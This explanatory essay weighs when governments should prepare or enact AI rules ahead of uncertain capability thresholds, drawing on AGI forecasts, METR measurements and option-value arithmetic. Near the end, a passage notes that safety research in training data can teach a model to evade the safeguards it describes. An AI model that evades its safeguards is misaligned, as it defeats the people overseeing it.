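# Timing institutional reform ahead of uncertain AI capability thresholds

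## What it means to plan for a threshold without a date

Planning for a capability threshold means preparing laws and public institutions for a level of AI ability that developers have not yet reached, without knowing when they will. Legislatures usually pass laws some years after a harm appears and people complain. This works well enough when harms grow slowly and a late law can still repair them. Advocates of planning ahead doubt that either condition will hold for AI. Opponents question whether anyone can write a good rule for a technology nobody has seen.

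Suppose a government wants to require companies to get a licence before releasing AI systems that would let an amateur attack a power grid. It must first pass a statute, set up an agency, hire people who can test these systems, and settle on tests that would survive a legal challenge. Say this takes four years, and respectable forecasts of when the first such system will arrive range from one year to twenty years from now.

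Suppose a licensing regime takes four years to build. If the government starts today and the system arrives in a year, the country goes three years without the licence. If the system takes twenty years, firms and taxpayers pay for the regime for sixteen years before it has anything to license, and by then its rules describe machines that nobody uses any more. If the government instead waits for a clear sign, and the sign comes one year before the system does, the licence is three years late whether the system arrives in 2027 or in 2046. For a government that waits, the delay is the time it needs to build the measure minus the notice it gets, so it does not depend on when the system arrives.

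### The basic terms

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which existing rules or institutions are likely to stop being adequate. Winter and Bullock (2026) give an example from software security in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They argue that the law was already behind this ability when it appeared, because a company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law, even though it might have done significant harm.

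*Lead time* is the time between deciding to adopt a measure and having it work. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, and passing a law is only part of the lead time. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers themselves take years.

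*Warning time* is the interval between the first convincing sign that a threshold is near and its crossing. It can be short. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to remain beyond AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models. Warning time can also be negative, meaning that the crossing comes before the first convincing sign, because developers do not always know at first what their own systems can do.

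An *incremental measure* is a limited change made within existing institutions. For example, under President Biden the US Bureau of Industry and Security, an export-control agency, proposed that companies building the most advanced AI systems report their safety tests to it. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A *fundamental reform* changes who holds power, money or legal authority. Examples would be an agency that could forbid companies to develop an AI system until they had proved it safe, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, or a new tax base to replace falling revenue from wages. The distinction matters for timing because fundamental reforms usually have longer lead times and are harder to undo.

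### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of planning for a threshold without a date in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted by the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018); once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. A young technology can still take many forms, but its effects show only when large numbers of people use it. By then companies have invested in it and users have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist a change.

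Collingridge thought planning was still possible despite his dilemma, though a strict reading of it would make planning pointless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work, where he recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more room for a change of mind than one built around a few very large plants.

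Later experience also counts against the strict reading. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, splits the dilemma into two requirements, knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it, and asks which one was missing in each case. Industrial democracies have managed many risks well since 1980. The risks of air pollution were known, because even a new engine emits familiar gases. The risks of nuclear power and airliners were less well known, but competent organisations ran a limited number of highly engineered systems and could build caution into them. Parson's hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description closely. But as with nuclear power, only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, which makes control easier than if thousands did.

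Marchant (2011) described the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, observing that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. He argued that, as a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them and others fall under no rules at all.

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a finding by the research group METR that the length of software task an AI system can complete had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, task length would double about five times, a thirtyfold increase, between the first draft of a law and its adoption three years later. Growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days according to METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026). Task length measures ability, not harm, so this growth doesn't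 prove that a law drafted three years ago is a bad law, but it does mean that the drafters were looking at very different systems.

Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem overlap but call for different remedies, although Technology Liberation Front treats the first as, in a sense, a restatement of the second. Faster procedure helps only with delay, and a parliament that could legislate overnight would still not know what to forbid in a technology's first years. Better information mostly helps a parliament decide what to forbid, but it could still take too long to act even with perfect foresight.

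Some lawyers reject the premise that law should try to keep up with technology. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article, argues for doing less because forecasts of technology are unreliable, early statutes invite biased enforcement and capture by the industries they regulate, and general legal principles adapt well when judges apply them case by case. This may well be right for many uses of AI, but it assumes that harms arrive one at a time and that a court can put them right afterwards. People who believe in a dangerous threshold reject that assumption.

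### A rule made too early

Winter and Bullock's example of failed anticipation is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. In 1987, Sony had introduced digital audio tape, which allowed perfect copies, even of other digital copies. Record companies had tolerated home taping partly because a cassette copied from another cassette sounded worse than the original.

Congress responded with a bargain, described in Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026). Makers and importers of digital recorders paid 2 per cent of each device's price, at least $1 and at most $8, into a fund for musicians, publishers and record companies. They also had to build in a lock that let users copy an original but not copy the copy. In return, consumers could record music for their own use without risking a lawsuit.

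The Act applied to devices whose primary purpose was recording music. Consumers soon began copying music on computers, which were exempt from both the levy and the copying lock because they had other purposes. The record companies argued that the Act covered the Rio, a pocket MP3 player, but lost in a federal appeals court in 1999. The royalty fund held over $5 million in 2000 and had paid out everything by 2015.

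Winter and Bullock blame the difficulty of prediction, because the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. But Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, pointed out that the Senate's report had placed the typical personal computer outside the Act, and he thought the loophole was deliberate. Authors Alliance adds that any technologist in 1992 could have told Congress that music data would not stay inside music equipment. Congress could therefore have foreseen the problem. It tied its rule to one kind of machine while the kinds of machine were changing, and it did so in a statute, which only another statute could amend. For a planner, the case is better evidence against early rules that depend on a product's current form than against early rules in general.

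### A reaction that came too late

Early 2020 is an example of the opposite error. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists were dismissing COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. The number of infections on a given day was the wrong measure, because a quantity that keeps doubling stays small until shortly before it becomes very large.

Hallett's *Module 2 Report* for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls February 2020 "a lost month". The UK's four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus, but none of them had worked out a plan for a lockdown, which came on 23 March.

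*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of the epidemic in England to estimate how a different lockdown date would have changed the number of deaths up to 1 July 2020.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as it happened | 48,600 | |
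| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives, the figure Hallett also gives, and locking down a week later would have led to about 84,000 more deaths. In a separate simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, locking down a week earlier prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. These are modelled estimates, and Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn controls had also come earlier. Still, the two models give effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

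Another of Hallett's findings relevant to AI is that milder restrictions, imposed sooner, might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. By late March, ministers had delayed so long that only the harshest option was left. The governments were late again in the autumn, even though they had ample notice of the second wave, far better data and months of hard experience.

The comparison is limited because public health officials knew how a respiratory virus spreads and roughly what would slow it, whereas nobody knows as much about what follows when an AI system crosses a given threshold. Harm may grow unevenly even when measured ability grows steadily.

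Acting early can do serious harm, although in the two cases above it added only a few dollars to the price of a tape deck, while acting late led to thousands of deaths. Winter and Bullock also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries kept burning dirtier fuels. An article in Lawfare, a US site on law and security, describes the pacing problem as forcing governments to choose between premature regulation and continued study, and judges premature regulation more damaging. Kolt and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view for systems in which failures spread from one part to the next. They argue that the case for strong intervention in such systems may weaken with time, since an early step based on little information can still work, while a later one based on full information may not. Much of the disagreement depends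 on whether the rule or the harm is harder to reverse in a given case.

### Why a missing date changes the task

Planning is easier when the deadline is known, as it was for the year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so a machine might read "00" as 1900. Engineers disagreed about how much would break, but they knew the deadline was 1 January 2000. An organisation could count back from that date the months it needed to inventory all its systems, repair them and test them. This gave it a *decision point*, the latest date at which it could choose a measure and still have it working when needed.

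The four-year licence has no single decision date, because the date depends on when the dangerous system arrives. If it arrives in 2027, the government should have decided in 2023 and is already late. If it arrives in 2030, the decision is due now, in 2026. If it arrives in 2046, the government can wait until 2042, sixteen years from now.

The fixed Y2K deadline also helped politically, because it gave every supplier and customer the same timetable and kept finance ministries from asking for another year to decide. Officials who prepare for an undated threshold have to renew their case at every budget, and each year in which nothing happens makes that harder, even if the danger is as near as they say. Y2K programmers also knew that the two-digit year was the defect and how to repair it, whereas officials preparing for an AI threshold do not know when the trouble will come or, to a large extent,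 what it will be.

Without a date, planners have to work with lead times and warning time, which governments partly control and can improve under any forecast. Officials can get more warning, for example, by measuring AI systems regularly rather than relying on newspaper reports.

### The order of tasks

Planners first name a specific threshold, because "advanced AI" is too vague for them to work out which institution will fail or what might replace it. They then read the forecasts, chiefly to learn how widely they vary. Once they have named the threshold, they can list the measures it might call for and estimate how long each would take to build. Work on any measure that would take longer than the likely warning time has to begin before the warning comes, while the other measures can wait for signs that the threshold is near if someone keeps them ready.

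The easiest measures to justify taking immediately are *low-regret measures*, which are worth taking even if the threshold comes late or never. Many writers would put hiring government experts first among them. For fundamental reforms, a government can instead draft the statute, decide who would run the agency and try out its tests without yet giving it power over anyone. This can cut a four-year lead time to perhaps one or two years. The order of reforms matters because a reporting duty in force this year may provide the warning that a licensing regime will later depend on.

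Measures held in reserve need a *trigger*, a stated condition that, once met, requires a specified actor to take a specified action. Britain's experience in autumn 2020 is reason enough not to leave that step to judgement on the day. Someone also has to maintain the drafts, measurements and triggers through several changes of government, which is the argument for a *standing reform body*, a lasting public institution with that task. The last step is to test the whole arrangement against three cases, in which the threshold arrives in one year, in twenty years, or never.

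## Choosing the threshold and reading the forecasts

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters use the phrase for different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). One is a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and another is AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Players in war games in 2024 gave very different policy advice depending on which definition they used and how much time they thought they had.

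A planner can avoid much of this confusion by first asking which institution would fail. A licence for systems that could help an amateur attack a power grid needs a narrow threshold: the first system able to give that help. Unemployment insurance fails when people lose their jobs faster than the fund can pay them, whatever AI can do. Neither threshold is defined in terms of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may arrive before AGI on any definition. A general score could miss these abilities, because AI systems are often expert at one task and poor at another.

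Regulators can count computing power, which makes it an attractive substitute for capability, but Sarma and colleagues consider it crude. The same amount of computing power can produce systems of different ability, companies can stay just below the threshold, and outsiders often cannot check the figures.

### Three stages and the policies that follow them

A capability can exist for some time before it affects most people, so Sarma and colleagues date three stages separately. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, companies build it into widely used products and ways of working. Finally, it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

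The gap between adopting a technology and seeing its economic effects can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI could spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

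Sarma and colleagues think security policy should follow the first stage. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it, so government testers need access to systems before release. A high test score alone does not show whether a new ability will give attackers an advantage over defenders in practice. But Sarma and colleagues would still plan security measures around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing laboratory too early is a much smaller mistake than being unprepared for a dangerous system.

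Labour policy can follow measured economic effects, such as job losses, falling wages and changes in productivity. Officials can use these to identify the workers who need help, which they cannot do by testing an AI model. Support for research and training should stay steady whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

Sarma and colleagues qualify their advice on labour by noting that more generous unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years to legislate and set up. A government can therefore wait for the statistics before it starts a retraining programme, but it needs to have built the programme by then. If AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, even a finished programme may disappoint, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

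The three stages are a way to sort policies, and the boundaries between them will be less clear in real events. Sarma and colleagues describe their review as a synthesis of other people's research, and disclose that language models drafted most of the prose while RAND staff directed and checked it.

### What the forecasters expect

Most published forecasts concern the first stage. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025, forecasts when AI will reach the level of an *automated coder*. At that level, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate medians for two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

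*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) covers a more demanding event, the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Larger groups of forecasters answer broader questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about machines that outperform people at every task. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines its users' predictions and has to define AGI by specific tests so that it can settle the question. Sarma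 and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | Median | Earlier median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
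| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | about 2070, in 2020 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 2060, in 2022 |
| AI better than top professionals in non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | |

The AI Impacts respondents also put the full automation of labour at 2116, 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and consider it plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier.

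The table makes the movement look smoother than it was. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI back from about 2027 to about 2030, then brought his forecasts forward again in 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. By November they thought AI’s speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, mainly because of a METR report on progress inside Anthropic. The November update’s forecasts all put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

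AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, and the November update also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that intends to slow development, or expects companies to do so, should therefore treat the forecast dates as early estimates.

Others who accept the same evidence are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer.

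None of these forecasters has a track record on AGI, since it has not arrived. An analysis of 95 older predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts'. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, though the data on this are limited. The medians of the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel, both 24 years ahead, fall within that range. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the larger groups' forecasts as the safe choice.

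### Why measurement is weak near the frontier

Better measurement would narrow the disagreement, but the usual tests work worst on the most capable systems. MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, was supposed to challenge AI for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020, compared with about 90 per cent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86 per cent in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s, so the test barely separates them. Some scores may also reflect memory. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.

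AI progress was similarly fast on FrontierMath, the mathematics test that Terence Tao expected to remain difficult for years. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed it among the tests on which AI performed well below experts. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI, the organisation behind the test, had declared that tier saturated.

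METR's *time horizon* was an attempt at a longer-lasting measure. METR times human professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The estimate was nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. By May 2026, METR could say only that the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. METR can write longer tasks, but it must find people to spend days or weeks on each one while the models keep improving.

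The kind of task matters as much as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50 per cent horizon about twenty times higher on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but two or three times lower on a random sample of the work inside AI companies than on METR's. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have a horizon of about 200 hours on easily checked software tasks, but only three to five hours on ordinary company work. A planner worried about automated hacking might reasonably use the higher figure, because an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked. The lower figure is probably the better guide for office jobs.

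In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure badly overstate what AI can do in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening every month. Redwood Research compares real work with METR's tasks instead and sees no rapid growth in that gap, so both could be right. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI which handles long tasks in tests will soon handle them at work. However, it includes little from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

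Research automation is even harder to measure from outside. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own staff, and small differences in it can move a forecast by years. In the AI Futures Project's August model, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. He assumed that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives an automated coder in spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, the same calculation would give spring 2029. With his original twofold speed-up but a doubling time of ten months, it would give early 2030.

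Kokotajlo's doubling time relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a different kind of average, so they are not strictly comparable. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the benefit. METR thought its low result was biased downward, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study.

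METR had more access than most outsiders can get. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The data included test scores from three internal models better than any the public had seen. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), puts the underlying estimate at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

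The case also shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic had set its threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, and in August it said it had not reached that point. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below the threshold, but the threshold is well within the estimate's margin of error. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

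### From a median to a chance per term

A median does not directly tell a government how likely an event is during its own term. For a rough conversion, assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year for as long as the event has not happened. If the median is *m* years away, half the probability remains after *m* years and a quarter after 2*m*. The chance of arrival within *T* years is then

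1 − 0.5^(*T*/*m*).

A four-year term that begins in December 2026 starts about 1.5 years before Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder, mid-2028. The term is 2.67 times as long as that wait, so the formula gives a chance of about 84 per cent that an automated coder arrives during the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI, 2050, is about 23.5 years after the term starts, which gives about 11 per cent. That median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80 per cent chance, so the overall chance is about 9 per cent.

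The two medians are for different events, so their average would not be a forecast of either. An AI company could replace all its programmers while AI remained worse than good lawyers, teachers or managers at their jobs, so a planner could believe both figures.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is also crude. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, published a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. The first figure implies a yearly chance of about 24 per cent until 2030. If that rate continued, the chance by January 2035 would be about 90 per cent. His figure of 80 per cent implies that the yearly chance falls to about 13 per cent after 2030, which makes sense if an automated coder that has not appeared by then has probably met some obstacle. On these figures, the chance that one exists by December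 2030, when the term ends, is about 65 per cent.

Halstead's model produced higher numbers, 70 and nearly 90 per cent, and he lowered them partly to allow for things it might have missed. He published the lowered numbers before METR's report, so he would presumably give higher ones now. But a distribution like this is more useful to a finance ministry than a median, because it also shows how likely the ministry is to still be waiting in 2035.

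### A spread of dates and a warning time

These forecasts are too far apart to justify a single planning date. A government can reasonably plan for three dates, 2027, the early 2030s and around 2050, and should also allow for the possibility that the threshold never comes. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel leaves a 20 per cent chance that most of its members will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. None of these dates is a forecast of when AI could first help an amateur attack a power grid. For that, officials would have to ask specialists directly, preferably for the probability that it will happen by each of several given years.

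Warning time needs a separate estimate, and it depends on who sees the evidence. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, but the public did not see METR's account until November 2026, thirteen months later. There were earlier signs, and Mowshowitz complains that people should have believed what the companies were already saying. But a minister asking parliament for new powers would probably have needed METR's independent report.

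That report gave governments about thirteen months' warning if a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, and about seven if it arrives in the middle of that year. A measure with a four-year lead time would be roughly three years late either way. If earlier preparation had cut that lead time to one year, the measure would be just in time for the later date and five months late for the earlier one. A government inspector with regular access to Anthropic's internal test scores might have noticed the change in the first half of 2026, early enough to make up those five months.

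## Deciding what to do now and what to hold back

A government that cannot predict when AI will reach a capability threshold can still compare the harm from acting too early with the harm from acting too late. Economists developed a theory for such choices by asking when a company should build a factory.

### When waiting pays

The simplest rule for an investment is to go ahead if the expected benefits exceed the costs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule is incomplete for an irreversible project, because a company that builds today gives up the chance to learn more and decide later. The economists Dixit and Pindyck developed the point into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has some value whenever new information might change the decision, even though that information will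 never be complete.

Suppose a licensing regime costs 100 units to set up, which the government can never recover. There is an even chance that a dangerous AI system is coming. If it is, the regime prevents 300 units of harm, and if not, it prevents none. Building the regime now gives an expected gain of 150 − 100 = 50 units. The government can also wait a year to find out whether the danger is real. If it is, the government builds the regime then, but the delay lets through 40 units of harm, so the gain is 300 − 40 − 100 = 160. If it isn't, the government spends nothing. The expected gain from waiting is half of 160, or 80 units, which is 30 more than from building now.

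Waiting is better here because the delay does fairly little damage. If it allowed more than 100 units of harm, the government would do better to build now. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) weighs the sunk costs of a regulation against the "sunk benefits" of the damage it avoids. A government can't recover money spent on an unnecessary agency, which is a reason to wait. But some harm is just as permanent, and that is a reason to act early. For example, no government can take back a dangerous AI model after a foreign power has copied it.

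The example assumes that the regime works as soon as the government decides on it. If the regime takes longer to build than the warning allows, a government that waits for the warning will be late, however good its information is.

Economists who add construction time to the theory find that the case for waiting can weaken or disappear. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, the best plan under uncertainty is the same as the best plan for a known future if construction takes long enough and future money isn't discounted. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment in quick projects but, over some range, encourages it in slow ones. A company that waits for good news may still be building when conditions are good. These models describe profit-seeking firms, so they are only a loose guide for a government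 trying to prevent harm.

### A worked comparison

Take a reform that needs four years to build, or one year if the government has already drafted the law, chosen the agency and tried out the tests. Each year without the reform after the threshold costs 100 units, and the chance of crossing the threshold in any given year is 10 per cent. The expected yearly loss is then

chance of crossing × harm per year × (lead time − warning time),

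where the last term cannot fall below zero. With no warning, an unprepared government loses 10% × 100 × 4 = 40 units a year on average, and a prepared one loses 10.

| State of the reform | No warning | One year's warning | Four years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Prepared, one year from working | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Already in force | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Preparation is therefore worth up to 30 units a year if there is no warning. It is worth the same with one year's warning, when it closes the gap completely. With four years' warning it is worth nothing, because the government could start from scratch when the sign came.

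Enacting the whole reform now saves only 10 units a year more than preparation, and only if there is no warning. Suppose the reform costs 50 units a year to run, counting the agency's budget and the burden on companies. The extra saving is proportional to the chance of crossing the threshold, so enacting the reform now is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 50 per cent a year.

Compared with doing nothing, however, enactment is worthwhile once the yearly chance exceeds 12.5 per cent. At 20 per cent, it saves 80 units at a cost of 50, but preparation would save 60 for far less. Much of the argument about early regulation may arise because some people compare enactment with doing nothing and others compare it with preparation.

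If preparation costs 5 units a year, it is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance is above about 1.7 per cent, and the chance that would justify enactment falls slightly, to 45 per cent. The forecasts in the previous section span most of that range. Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder implies a yearly chance of about 37 per cent at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI implies about 3 per cent at the same date, or slightly less after allowing for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If the yearly chance that AI becomes able to help an amateur attack a power grid lies between these two estimates, a government with these costs should prepare the licence but not yet enact it.

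### What the comparison leaves out

The figures are for a government that has already finished its reform or preparation. A reform that parliament enacts today protects nobody until 2030. Preparation also takes time, so neither helps much if the threshold arrives next year.

The comparison also assumes that the early rule is the right one, but expert advice can change quickly. Watney writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers mostly favoured including their own research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law passed then that required companies to include this research would now be a hazard, and its supporters would have had time to organise to defend it.

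Suppose a badly designed regime gives no protection and takes four years to replace. If the chance of a bad design is one in four, enacting the regime leaves an expected loss of 10 units a year, the same as preparing a draft without enacting it. If the chance is higher, enactment protects people less well than an unenacted draft, even if the regime costs nothing to run. A draft can be wrong too, but officials can rewrite it before anyone depends on it and opposes the change.

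Other omissions favour early enactment. If each year without the reform causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, enactment is worthwhile at a 5 per cent yearly chance of crossing the threshold. The timing of the harm also matters. If the whole loss of 400 units falls on the day the threshold is crossed, as it might with a single catastrophic attack, preparation without warning doesn't reduce the loss, because even a prepared government needs another year to bring the regime into force. Preparation helps against a sudden disaster only if the warning is at least as long as the remaining lead time. A government that fears such a disaster should therefore put more of its effort into getting a warning, or into cutting that last year to a few weeks.

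### The argument from unequal costs

Advocates of early action often say that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards and regulation could become chaotic. If the change comes in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will only have acquired its testing laboratories and experts early, and these are useful anyway.

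However, money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Compliance costs weigh more on start-ups than on large companies, and rules that hinder open-source development could leave a few companies with even more power. Badly written rules could also obstruct the use of AI to defend against attacks. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because they are spread thinly and come late, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution, since every extra expense looks small beside a catastrophe.

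Both sides can be right, because they are mostly describing different policies. Supporters of acting early consider the cost of laboratories and staff, while opponents mainly consider the downsides of restricting companies. The case for acting early is therefore strong for a testing laboratory and much weaker for a licence.

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, trend tracking and forums for international coordination are worth having whether it comes in 2030 or 2050, and would remain useful if a quite different kind of AI replaced today's. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is close, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs does only if it is distant. Sarma and colleagues still see a place for policies that depend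 on the date, but they want governments to state the date they are assuming and review it as evidence comes in.

In the worked comparison, preparation is worthwhile whether the yearly chance of reaching the threshold is 3 per cent or 37 per cent. Enactment is worthwhile in neither case, and would be only if the threshold were more likely than not to arrive within about 14 months. Preparation therefore belongs in the first group and enactment in the second. But the value of measures in the first group also depends somewhat on when the threshold arrives. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, much of this investment would mature too late, and conclude that governments should begin at once with whatever they can finish quickly.

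### Building capacity and holding back rules

Winter and Bullock's *radical optionality* is the most developed version of this strategy. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they hire experts, collect information from AI companies and give agencies adaptable legal powers. They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that companies will develop it within ten years.
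- Nobody knows much about what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
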